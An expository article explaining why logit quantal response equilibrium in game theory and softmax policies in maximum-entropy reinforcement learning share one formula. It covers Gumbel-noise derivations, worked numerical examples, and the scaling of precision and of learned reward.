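# The equivalence between quantal response choice and softmax policies in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

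## What are quantal response equilibrium and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning?

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a game theory concept for predicting how people play when they tend to choose the better option but don't always do so. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced it to economics in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995). Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is a machine learning method for training a software agent to collect reward while keeping its choices somewhat random. Both use the same formula, which multiplies each option's value by the same number and makes the option's probability proportional to the exponential of the result.

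### Players who make mistakes

A game consists of players, the actions available to each player, and their payoffs. Each player wants to maximize their own payoff, a number that depends on what everyone does. A player who chooses an action at random, with fixed probabilities, plays a mixed strategy. Each action has an expected payoff given the other players' mixed strategies, and a best response is any strategy that maximizes the player's expected payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies.

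In matching pennies, two players each show Heads or Tails; the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players show Heads half the time. If the second player instead shows Heads with probability 0.7, the first player's expected payoff is 0.4 from Heads and −0.4 from Tails, so the best response is to always show Heads. This would still be the best response if the probability were 0.51 and the advantage of Heads only 0.04, because best response depends on which action has the higher expected payoff, not on how much higher it is.

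People in laboratory experiments do not behave like this. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) reviews evidence from the centipede game, in which two players pass a growing pot back and forth until one of them takes it. The first player can take $4 and leave $1 for the other. If the first player passes, the second can take $8 and leave $2, and so on for a known number of stages. Taking is best at the last stage, so it is also best at the stage before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first move. The game therefore ends at the first move in every Nash equilibrium. In experiments from 1992, fewer than 10% of first movers took the money, even after repeated play with randomly matched partners. The rate of taking was higher in later experiments with potential payoffs in the thousands of dollars, but it was still far below 100%.

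So the theory predicts behavior incorrectly, but incentives still matter, and people make errors that lose little payoff more often than errors that lose a lot. Goeree and colleagues conclude that a better theory's predictions should depend on payoff differences. It should also give every action some positive probability, because a theory that rules out an action is contradicted the first time someone takes it.

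The logit choice rule meets both requirements. If u(a) is the expected payoff of option a, the rule picks a with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{\exp(\lambda\,u(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\lambda\,u(b))}$$

where the sum runs over all the options and λ, the precision, is zero or more. At λ = 0 every option is equally likely. As λ grows the rule approaches exact maximisation. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works out the numbers for matching pennies against the opponent who shows Heads 70% of the time: the first player shows Heads with probability 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.690 at λ = 1 and 0.982 at λ = 5.

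The exponentials in the logit rule avoid two defects of an older rule, due to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which divides each payoff by the sum of the payoffs. Luce's rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and adding the same constant to every payoff changes its probabilities, although this makes no strategic difference in a game. Exponentials are always positive, so the logit rule can handle negative payoffs. An added constant cancels from the rule's numerator and denominator, so with two options only the difference between their payoffs affects the probabilities.

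This is still a rule for one player who knows what the opponents will do. McKelvey and Palfrey's step was to apply a rule of this kind to everybody at once. Write π<sub>i</sub>(a) for the probability that player i gives to action a, and u<sub>i</sub>(a, π<sub>−i</sub>) for the expected payoff of a when the other players use their own mixed strategies π<sub>−i</sub>. A logit quantal response equilibrium is a set of strategies for which

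$$\pi_i(a)=\frac{\exp(\lambda\,u_i(a,\pi_{-i}))}{\sum_b \exp(\lambda\,u_i(b,\pi_{-i}))}$$

holds for every player and every action together. The probabilities on the left also sit inside the payoffs on the right, so the players respond noisily but have correct beliefs about each other's noise. QRE in general allows other response functions in place of the logit.

An example from Goeree and colleagues makes the circularity concrete. Two players each choose between two locations. Location 2 is always worth 1/2. Location 1 is worth 5/3 to a player who has it alone and 2/3 to a player who shares it. Even shared, location 1 is better, so in the Nash equilibrium both players go there. Let p be the probability that a player chooses location 1. Its expected payoff is then 5/3 − p, and a logit QRE is a p that satisfies

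$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\lambda(5/3-p-1/2))}$$

The solution is 0.631 at λ = 1 and 0.838 at λ = 5. One player's mistakes make location 1 less crowded and therefore more attractive to the other. Each player's error rate thus depends on the opponent's error rate as well as on λ, which is why we need an equilibrium concept and not only a noisy version of individual choice.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE exists. They also proved that, as the error shrinks to zero, the equilibria of the logit version approach a subset of the Nash equilibria, and that in almost all games this process selects exactly one. They fitted the model to data from a variety of experiments by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter value that makes the observed play most probable.

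### Agents with a bonus for randomness

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as a class of methods for sequential decision tasks in which an agent interacts with an environment. At each step, the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random. A policy π(a | s), which would be called a strategy in a game, gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward t steps away has weight γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

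*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses an example small enough to check by hand. Each period, a manager keeps or replaces a bus engine whose mileage is either low or high. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1 and carries a 50% chance that the mileage turns high. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and the mileage stays high. Replacement costs 0.5 and brings the mileage back to low. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy is to keep the engine at low mileage and replace it at high mileage. The gap in Q-value between the better and worse actions is 1.03 at low mileage and 0.23 at high mileage.

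That policy is deterministic, and this is typical. When the only aim is expected reward there is nothing to gain from mixing, except where two actions tie exactly. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning changes the aim. It adds to the reward a bonus for spreading probability over the actions, which it measures by the Shannon entropy of the policy in the current state:

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(b\mid s)}$$

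Entropy is zero when one action is certain. As *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) notes, it can never exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely. For two actions an even split has entropy 0.693 and a 90/10 split 0.325. The agent then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\right]$$

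The number α, the temperature, is the price the objective puts on entropy. At α = 0 the ordinary problem returns, and as α grows without limit the best policy becomes uniform. For anything in between the best policy is the softmax policy,

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/\alpha)}$$

The Q-values in this formula include future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards, and they solve a modified recursion called the soft Bellman equation. For the bus engine at α = 0.1, solving that recursion gives a policy that replaces a high-mileage engine about 90% of the time. Replacing a low-mileage engine loses over four times as much value as keeping a high-mileage one, and the policy does it about three times in 100,000. The policy makes small mistakes more often than large ones, as people do in laboratory experiments, although nobody designed this objective to describe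 people.

### One formula, many names

Take a single decision with no future. The Q-value of an action is then just its expected payoff, and the two rules stand side by side as

$$\frac{\exp(\lambda\,u(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\lambda\,u(b))}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(b)/\alpha)}$$

The logit response and the softmax policy are the same function when u = Q and λ = 1/α, so a precision of 5 corresponds to a temperature of 0.2. *EvoQRE* (2026), a paper on simulating road traffic, includes a formal proposition that, when the opponents' behaviour is fixed, the optimal entropy-regularised policy coincides with the logit response at λ = 1/α.

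The equivalence is easy to miss because nearly every literature has its own letter for the parameter and its own name for the rule. Economists who study sequential choice write σ for the temperature, as in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026).

| Symbol for the precision | Names for the rule | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| λ | logit choice, logit quantal response | Goeree and colleagues; Garrido-Merchán |
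| 1/α | softmax policy, logit best response | *EvoQRE* |
| 1/τ | softmax policy, Boltzmann policy | Rawat; Garrido-Merchán |
| 1/σ | multinomial logit, softmax | Rawat and Rust |
| 1/δ | softmax best response | *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* |
| β | Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution | statistical physics, some work on inferring rewards |

"Smoothed best response", common in work on learning in games, is a wider term that takes in the logit rule and others like it.

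Some symbols are easy to misread. In Rawat and Rust, as in much of economics, β is the discount factor, not the precision, while α is the step size of a learning algorithm. Most authors use "softmax" to mean the probabilities, but others use it for the log-sum-exp value, (1/λ) log Σ exp(λQ), a single number that smoothly approximates the largest Q-value.

### Two histories

The economic work began with psychology experiments that asked people which of two lights or two sounds was more intense. Their answers followed the true difference, with some randomness when the difference was small. Luce's ratio rule of 1959 turned such frequencies into a theory of choice. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden derived the logit formula from a random utility model, in which people choose the option they like best but the researcher cannot observe part of what they like. If that part follows a particular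 distribution (the Gumbel), the choices look like logit choices to the researcher. John Rust extended the model in 1987 to people who plan ahead and applied it to the replacement of bus engines. Economists therefore already had a well-tested statistical model of individual choice when McKelvey and Palfrey brought the rule into game theory in 1995, and the two present their work as the use of such standard models in a game. Their *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) treats games with several moves and defines agent quantal response equilibrium.

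In machine learning, entropy began as a practical trick. Rawat recounts that Williams and Peng used it in 1991 to stop learning algorithms from settling too early on one action. The principled version came from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues modelled drivers' noisy, imperfect route choices with a maximum-entropy distribution over whole sequences of decisions. Brian Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis developed the idea into maximum causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer, in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), call the most popular formulation of the inverse problem. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues then used entropy to produce behaviour rather than explain it. Their soft Q-learning (2017) learns the Q-values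 of the entropy-regularised problem. Rawat and Rust point out that the optimal policy for this problem is always mixed, so the agent keeps trying every action, which Q-learning requires to converge and a purely greedy agent does not do. Soft actor-critic (2018) trains a policy network and a value network together on the same objective.

### A rule for one, a condition on several

The logit rule and the softmax policy both describe one decision-maker who faces given values, while quantal response equilibrium is a condition on several decision-makers whose values depend on each other's choices. Garrido-Merchán explains in programming terms that any implementation can turn a list of Q-values into softmax probabilities, but equilibrium also requires those probabilities to reproduce the same Q-values when every player uses them.

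Recent usage blurs this distinction a little because papers on learning in games have adopted the economists' term. Murphy uses "entropy regularized Nash equilibria" and quantal response equilibria as names for the same concept. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives each player in a two-player zero-sum game an entropy bonus and calls the unique solution the QRE, and *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) does the same for zero-sum games with several steps. In all these cases, the term still refers to the joint solution, not to either player's policy.

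The two-location game shows how a maximum-entropy policy can differ from a quantal response equilibrium. Suppose that λ = 1 and that a player expects the opponent to choose location 1 half the time. The logit response is to choose location 1 with probability 0.661. But an opponent who reasons the same way also plays 0.661, and the response to that is 0.624. The response to 0.624 is 0.632, and the sequence converges to 0.631, the only probability that is a response to itself. A maximum-entropy learner trained against an opponent fixed at 0.5 would stop at 0.661, which solves its own problem exactly but leaves the pair out of equilibrium.

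## Why do noisy payoffs and an entropy bonus give the same choice probabilities?

An agent with noisy payoffs sees a random amount added to each payoff and takes the option with the largest total. Its choices vary only because of the noise, whereas an agent with an entropy bonus always randomises on purpose. Their choice probabilities agree because the two agents solve the same maximisation problem, apart from an added constant.

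Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three options, A, B and C, whose Q-values (here, expected payoffs) are 1, 0.5 and 0. At λ = 1, their exponentials are 2.718, 1.649 and 1, which add up to 5.367. Dividing each exponential by this total gives 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, the choice probabilities that both derivations must produce.

### From noisy payoffs to logit probabilities

Game theorists usually define quantal response equilibrium in terms of noisy payoffs. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) add a random perturbation to each action's expected payoff, and the player chooses the action with the largest sum. They note that most applications assume the perturbations are independent draws from an extreme value distribution, which leads to the logit rule.

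That distribution is the Gumbel. A Gumbel shock ε with scale 1/λ has the cumulative distribution function F (the probability that the shock is at most x) and the density f:

$$F(x)=\exp(-e^{-\lambda x}),\qquad f(x)=\lambda e^{-\lambda x}\exp(-e^{-\lambda x})$$

The distribution is skewed to the right. At λ = 1, a shock falls below −2 less than 0.1% of the time but exceeds 3 about 5% of the time. A larger λ shrinks all shocks by the same factor.

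The agent sees every shock before it chooses. If the shocks for A, B and C are 0.2, 1.4 and −0.5, adding them to the Q-values gives totals of 1.2, 1.9 and −0.5, so the agent chooses B. An observer who knows the Q-values but not the shocks can only work out the probability that each option has the highest total. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) sets out the following calculation for shocks of any scale.

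Pick an option a and suppose that its shock is x. It beats option b if ε(b) is below x + Q(a) − Q(b), which has probability F(x + Q(a) − Q(b)). The shocks are independent, so the chance of beating every rival is the product of these probabilities. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

$$P(a)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f(x)\prod_{b\neq a}F\big(x+Q(a)-Q(b)\big)\,dx$$

Ties have probability zero and need no separate treatment. Now substitute y = e<sup>−λx</sup>. Then dy = −λe<sup>−λx</sup>dx, so f(x)dx turns into −e<sup>−y</sup>dy, and the factor for each rival turns into

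$$F\big(x+Q(a)-Q(b)\big)=\exp\big(-y\,e^{\lambda(Q(b)-Q(a))}\big)$$

As x goes from −∞ to ∞, y goes from ∞ down to 0, and putting the limits back in ascending order removes the minus sign. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so what remains is

$$P(a)=\int_0^\infty \exp\Big(-y\Big[1+\sum_{b\neq a}e^{\lambda(Q(b)-Q(a))}\Big]\Big)dy=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{b\neq a}e^{\lambda(Q(b)-Q(a))}}$$

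because the integral of e<sup>−cy</sup> from 0 to ∞ is 1/c. Multiplying the top and bottom by e<sup>λQ(a)</sup> gives the logit choice rule:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda Q(b)}}$$

For option A in the example, the denominator before the last step is 1 + e<sup>−0.5</sup> + e<sup>−1</sup> = 1.974, and 1/1.974 is 0.506.

The sum in the logit rule thus comes from the product over rivals. With Gumbel shocks each rival contributes an exponential in the same variable y, and the exponents simply add. Normal shocks, for instance, do not combine this way and leave an integral with no closed form. (How special the Gumbel distribution is in this respect is a question for the later section on assumptions.)

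### From an entropy bonus to the same probabilities

The agent with the entropy bonus has no shocks to look at. It chooses the probabilities themselves, to maximise

$$J(p)=\sum_a p(a)Q(a)-\alpha\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

where the probabilities must add up to 1. Lagrange's method handles the constraint by subtracting a multiple η of its violation:

$$L=\sum_a p(a)Q(a)-\alpha\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)-\eta\Big(\sum_a p(a)-1\Big)$$

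At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(a) must be zero. The derivative of p log p is log p + 1, so the condition is

$$Q(a)-\alpha\log p(a)-\alpha-\eta=0$$

Solving for p(a) gives

$$p(a)=e^{Q(a)/\alpha}\cdot e^{-1-\eta/\alpha}$$

The last factor is the same for every option, so the probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). Since they add up to 1, the factor must be one over the sum of those exponentials, which gives the softmax policy. This policy is the same as the logit rule when α = 1/λ.

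Probabilities also can't be negative. The calculation left out this constraint, but including it wouldn't change the result. The slope of −p log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, so moving a small enough amount of probability to an unused option always raises the entropy bonus by more than it lowers the expected payoff. The best policy therefore gives every option a positive probability, however low its payoff.

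Because entropy is strictly concave, the distribution at which the derivative is zero is the only one that maximizes J. If two different distributions tied for the highest value of J, a distribution halfway between them would have the average of their expected payoffs but more than the average of their entropies. Its J would be higher than theirs, so no such tie is possible.

Without the entropy term, this argument fails because any mixture of two options tied for best is equally good, and the best response can change abruptly when a Q-value changes slightly. The softmax policy is unique and changes smoothly with the Q-values. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* relies on both properties to prove that repeated best responses converge.

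There is another way to check the answer, without derivatives, and it also measures how much any other policy loses. Write V for the log-sum-exp value, α log Σ exp(Q(b)/α), and π for the softmax policy. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives Q(a) = V + α log π(a). Put this into J(p) for an arbitrary distribution p:

$$J(p)=V-\alpha\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from π, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when p = π and positive otherwise. So no policy can score above V, and only softmax reaches it. Garrido-Merchán calls this result the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula, and physicists know it as the Gibbs variational principle.

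In the example, V is log 5.367 = 1.680. Always choosing A gives a payoff of 1 and zero entropy, so J is 1. Choosing uniformly gives an average payoff of 0.5 and the largest possible entropy, log 3 = 1.099, so J is 1.599, which is close to V at this temperature. The softmax policy has an expected payoff of 0.660 and an entropy of 1.020, so J is 1.680, which equals V.

### The best values match too

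The argument that these are one problem, and not two that happen to share a solution, is that their optimal values also match up to a constant. The largest expected total for the agent with noisy payoffs is V plus a constant that does not depend on the Q-values.

This follows from a property of the Gumbel distribution. The largest total is at most x exactly when every total is at most x, and independence turns that into a product:

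$$\Pr\Big(\max_a\,[Q(a)+\varepsilon(a)]\le x\Big)=\prod_a\exp\big(-e^{-\lambda(x-Q(a))}\big)=\exp\Big(-e^{-\lambda x}\sum_a e^{\lambda Q(a)}\Big)$$

The sum of exponentials is e<sup>λV</sup> by the definition of V, so the right-hand side equals exp(−e<sup>−λ(x−V)</sup>). This is a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/λ, shifted by V. The largest of several payoffs with Gumbel noise therefore has the same distribution as a single payoff of V with the same noise.

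Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* uses this property to reach the logit rule without integrating over all rivals. Option A wins if it beats the best of the others, which can be treated as a single option. In the example, B and C merge into one rival with base value log(1.649 + 1) = 0.974. The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks of equal scale follows the logistic distribution, so A wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(1−0.974)</sup>), which is again 0.506. Bierlaire notes that the scales must be equal because the maximum of Gumbel variables with different scales is not a Gumbel variable.

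The expected maximum is V plus the mean of an unshifted shock. Substituting y = e<sup>−λx</sup> in the formula for the mean gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]=-\frac{1}{\lambda}\int_0^\infty e^{-y}\log y\,dy=\frac{\gamma_E}{\lambda}$$

where γ<sub>E</sub> ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant (the subscript is there to avoid confusion with the discount factor γ). Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\,[Q(a)+\varepsilon(a)]\Big]=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_a e^{\lambda Q(a)}+\frac{\gamma_E}{\lambda}$$

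In the example, the expected maximum is 1.680 + 0.577 = 2.257. Many authors remove the constant by subtracting γ<sub>E</sub>/λ from every shock, so that the shocks have mean zero. This affects no choice, because all the totals fall by the same amount. *A simple city equilibrium model with an application to teleworking* (2022) works through the integral for these centred shocks and shows that the expected maximum is exactly the log-sum-exp value.

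Economists met this value long before reinforcement learning did. McFadden's name for the expected maximum, under any distribution of shocks, was the surplus function.

V is always larger than the largest Q-value, by at most (log n)/λ, where n is the number of options. This follows from taking logarithms, because the sum of exponentials is larger than its largest term and at most n times that term. The excess reaches (log n)/λ when all the options are equally good. For an agent with noisy payoffs, the excess is the gain from choosing after seeing the shocks instead of committing to the best option in advance.

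### Where the entropy comes from

The expected maximum is the expected payoff of the chosen option plus the expected shock to that option. In the example, the expected payoff is 0.660, so the expected shock to the chosen option is 2.257 − 0.660 = 1.597. The average shock across all options, chosen or not, is only 0.577. The difference, 1.020, is the entropy of the choice probabilities.

To see why, consider the probability density of the event that option a wins with a total of t. Its own shock must equal t − Q(a), and every other total must fall below t:

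$$f(t-Q(a))\prod_{b\neq a}F(t-Q(b))=\lambda e^{-\lambda(t-Q(a))}\exp\Big(-e^{-\lambda t}\sum_b e^{\lambda Q(b)}\Big)$$

Since e<sup>λQ(a)</sup> = P(a)e<sup>λV</sup>, the right-hand side is P(a) multiplied by the density of the maximum. The option that wins and the size of the winning total are therefore independent. Whichever option wins, the average winning total is V + γ<sub>E</sub>/λ, so the average shock that option a has when it wins is

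$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(a)\mid a\text{ wins}]=V-Q(a)+\frac{\gamma_E}{\lambda}=\frac{\gamma_E}{\lambda}-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log P(a)$$

Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, trace this formula to McFadden's 1978 work. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) gives a longer proof that combines all the alternatives to *a* into one Gumbel variable, then integrates over the two remaining variables.

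| Option | Q-value | Probability | −log P | Average shock when it wins | Average total when it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.506 | 0.680 | 1.257 | 2.257 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.307 | 1.180 | 1.757 | 2.257 |
| C | 0 | 0.186 | 1.680 | 2.257 | 2.257 |
| Average over choices | 0.660 | | 1.020 | 1.597 | 2.257 |

A poor option wins only when its shock is unusually large. C starts one unit behind A, and when it wins its shock is on average exactly one unit larger than A's is when A wins. Averaging the shocks over the options, each weighted by how often it wins, gives

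$$\sum_a P(a)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(a)\mid a\text{ wins}]=\frac{\gamma_E}{\lambda}+\frac{1}{\lambda}H(P)$$

With α = 1/λ, the second term is the entropy bonus αH. Rawat and Rust use shocks with mean zero, so the constant disappears and the bonus equals the expected value of the part of the reward that the agent sees but the researcher does not. Whether the agent enjoys that part depends on what the shocks represent.

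The entropy is a product of selection. An agent that ignored the shocks and drew A, B or C from a bag with probabilities 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 would have the same entropy and get nothing for it. Its average shock would be 0.577 like anyone else's. Here are four ways of choosing in the example, all for an agent with noisy payoffs at λ = 1:

| Way of choosing | Average payoff | Average shock | Total |
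|---|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 1.000 | 0.577 | 1.577 |
| Take the option with the largest shock | 0.500 | 1.676 | 2.176 |
| Take the option with the largest total | 0.660 | 1.597 | 2.257 |
| Draw with softmax probabilities, ignoring the shocks | 0.660 | 0.577 | 1.237 |

Subtracting 0.577 from the first three totals gives 1, 1.599 and 1.680, which are the scores J of the certain, uniform and softmax policies in the entropy problem.

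The match is no accident, because the entropy bonus is the most that any way of choosing can gain from the shocks at given choice frequencies. Take any rule that picks options after seeing the shocks. Let p(a) be how often it picks a, and let s be the average shock it collects. Now imagine the same rule in a different problem, where the payoff of each option is α log p(a) and the shocks are as before. The log-sum-exp value of those payoffs is α log Σ p(a) = α log 1 = 0, so nobody can expect a total above γ<sub>E</sub>/λ there. The rule's own total is α Σ p(a) log p(a) + s, or s − αH(p). It follows that

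$$s\le\frac{\gamma_E}{\lambda}+\alpha H(p)$$

An agent that chooses the option with the largest total in the imagined problem reaches this limit. It picks each option a with frequency p(a), because p is the softmax policy for those payoffs.

The agent with noisy payoffs can therefore split its task in two. It first decides how often to pick each option, then collects the best shocks it can at those frequencies. These shocks add αH(p) plus a constant to its expected payoff, so the first step is to maximise Σ p(a)Q(a) + αH(p). This is the maximum-entropy objective, so both problems give the same choice probabilities.

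*Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Oğuz and Bray, 2026) proves that a choice among a few discrete options with random payoff shocks is equivalent to a problem without randomness in which the agent chooses a probability distribution. The result holds for shocks with any continuous density that covers all values. Fosgerau and colleagues reach the same conclusion and call the resulting bonus a generalised entropy. This bonus is always the average shock of the chosen option, and it is Shannon entropy when the shocks are independent Gumbel draws.

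### Choice probabilities as slopes

The log-sum-exp value also contains the choice probabilities. Differentiate it with respect to one Q-value:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial Q(a)}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\lambda e^{\lambda Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda Q(b)}}=P(a)$$

If B's payoff in the example rises from 0.50 to 0.51, V rises by 0.0031, which is B's probability of 0.307 times the increase of 0.01.

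With noisy payoffs, a small rise in B's payoff benefits the agent only when it takes B, which happens 30.7% of the time. The rise also makes the agent switch to B on a few occasions when another option was barely ahead, but switching gains almost nothing because the two totals were nearly equal. Similarly, in the entropy problem, the extra payoff raises J by p(B) times the increase even if the policy doesn't change, and adjusting the policy adds much less because it was already optimal.

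Economists call this relation the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem. It holds for many kinds of shock, not just Gumbel ones. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) derives a version without shocks, which requires only a regularised maximisation problem with a unique solution.

The mathematics behind that version is convex duality, which can be pictured using planes. For a fixed policy p, the score Σ p(a)Q(a) + αH(p) is linear in the Q-values, so its graph is a flat plane. The probabilities determine the plane's tilt, and the entropy bonus is its height where all the Q-values are zero. The uniform policy's plane has a height of 1.099 at that point and tilts gently. The plane for the policy that always takes A has a height of zero there and rises steeply as Q(A) increases.

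Each policy has such a plane, and V at any point is the height of the highest one there. A surface formed this way can only curve upwards, so V is convex. At Q-values of (1, 0.5, 0), the highest plane is the one for the policy (0.506, 0.307, 0.186). V touches that plane and has the same slope there, so the slope of V gives the choice probabilities.

The construction also works in reverse. The entropy of a policy can be recovered from V alone, as the smallest gap between the surface and a plane through the origin with that policy's tilt:

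$$\alpha H(p)=\min_Q\Big[V(Q)-\sum_a p(a)Q(a)\Big]$$

Log-sum-exp and negative entropy are convex conjugates, so each determines the other. The expected maximum payoff under Gumbel noise therefore determines the entropy bonus, and the bonus determines that expected maximum, apart from Euler's constant. *Monotone comparative statics under dual submodularity* (2023) gives this pair of functions as its elementary example of random utility.

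### The same example at λ = 10

At λ = 10, the shocks are a tenth as large and the temperature is 0.1. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.9933, 0.0067 and 0.00005, and the expected payoff is 0.9966. The entropy falls to 0.041, which the objective multiplies by the temperature to give a bonus of 0.004. The log-sum-exp value is 1.0007, barely above the best Q-value.

The noise calculation gives the same result. The average shock is now 0.058, and the expected maximum is 1.058. The chosen option's shock averages 0.062, only slightly more, because A wins almost regardless of its shock. C wins about once in 22,000 choices, and when it does, its shock averages 1.058, enough to offset a payoff one unit lower than A's.

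Garrido-Merchán uses these figures to warn that someone who gradually lowers the temperature during training may mistake a fall in the agent's reported value for a decline in its performance. As the temperature falls from 1 to 0.1, the agent's expected payoff rises by 0.337, but its entropy bonus falls by 1.016, so its reported value falls by 0.68, from 1.680 to 1.001. The bonus falls mostly because the agent spreads its choices much less, and partly because the objective gives less weight to the entropy that remains.

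## What does the precision parameter measure in each field?

Precision measures how strongly a payoff advantage of one unit changes the odds between two options, so its value depends on what counts as one unit. Dividing the logit formula for option a by the formula for option b gives

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=\exp\big(\lambda\,[u(a)-u(b)]\big)$$

At λ = 1, a payoff advantage of one unit makes action a 2.718 times as likely as action b. At λ = 2, half a unit has the same effect. An exponent has to be a pure number, so λ has units of one over payoff, such as per dollar, per cent, or per point in a game.

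If every payoff u is replaced with Ku + L, where K is positive, L cancels from the payoff difference and the exponent in the odds of choosing a over b becomes λK[u(a) − u(b)]. Dividing λ by K restores the original odds. For example, converting payoffs from dollars to cents makes them 100 times larger, so a λ of 2 must become 0.02 to predict the same behaviour. Only the product of λ and the payoff scale affects behaviour. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, apply the same argument to whole games, where rescaling the payoffs changes the λ that goes with each equilibrium but not the set of possible equilibria.

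The argument also works over many steps. If every reward and the temperature α triple, the Q-values triple too, and the softmax policy stays the same. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) omits α from most of its equations because dividing all rewards by α has the same effect. An agent that maximises reward alone has no such parameter to adjust, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change its best policy.

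### The scale of a learned reward

Developers of language models meet this issue in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then trains to earn the learned reward r, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π<sub>0</sub>, which is usually the model before this stage of training. If κ is the penalty coefficient, the optimal probability of a response y is

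$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\kappa\big)$$

Here the coefficient κ takes the place of the temperature. Multiplying the learned reward by c changes the exponent to cr(y)/κ, so the optimal policy depends on c and κ only through the ratio c/κ. A reward scale of 2 with a coefficient of 0.2 gives the same policy as a scale of 1 with a coefficient of 0.1. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that tuning both numbers is redundant. For example, a team that tries scales of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with each of the coefficients 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 does 25 training runs but covers only nine different ratios, and therefore nine different optimal policies.

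This result describes the optimum, which training runs may not reach. Multiplying the reward and the penalty by the same number also multiplies the gradients, which can act like a higher learning rate. But a team that wants faster learning can raise the learning rate directly.

The learned reward has an arbitrary scale. Reward models usually assume that people choose between two responses by the logit rule with λ = 1. If people prefer one response 73.1% of the time, the model learns a reward gap of 1, and if they prefer it 90% of the time, it learns a gap of 2.2. The larger gap could mean that the responses differ more in quality or that people chose more carefully, because choices reveal only the product of precision and reward scale. Pitis points out that the "right" temperature is undefined until the scale of the reward is fixed.

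### Precision as the size of the noise

For an agent with noisy payoffs, λ also determines how large the shocks are. The substitution y = e<sup>−λx</sup>, which gave the mean of a Gumbel shock, also gives its moment generating function, the expected value of e<sup>tε</sup>:

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{t\varepsilon}]=\int_0^\infty y^{-t/\lambda}e^{-y}\,dy=\Gamma(1-t/\lambda)$$

where Γ is the gamma function. The variance is the second derivative of the logarithm of this expression at t = 0, which works out as

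$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\lambda^2}\Big(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots\Big)=\frac{\pi^2}{6\lambda^2}$$

(In these two formulas, π is the number 3.14159, not a policy.) The standard deviation is therefore π/(√6 λ), or about 1.283/λ, so it falls from 1.283 at λ = 1 to 0.128 at λ = 10.

1/λ is proportional to the standard deviation of the shocks. Haile and colleagues mistakenly state in a footnote that it is proportional to the variance, but 1/λ is in units of payoff and a variance is in units of payoff squared. If two options are worth 1 and 0 and λ = 1, the better one is chosen with probability 0.731. Halving the variance of the shocks multiplies λ by √2 and raises this probability to 0.804. Someone who used the footnote to convert between variance and λ would double λ instead and predict 0.881.

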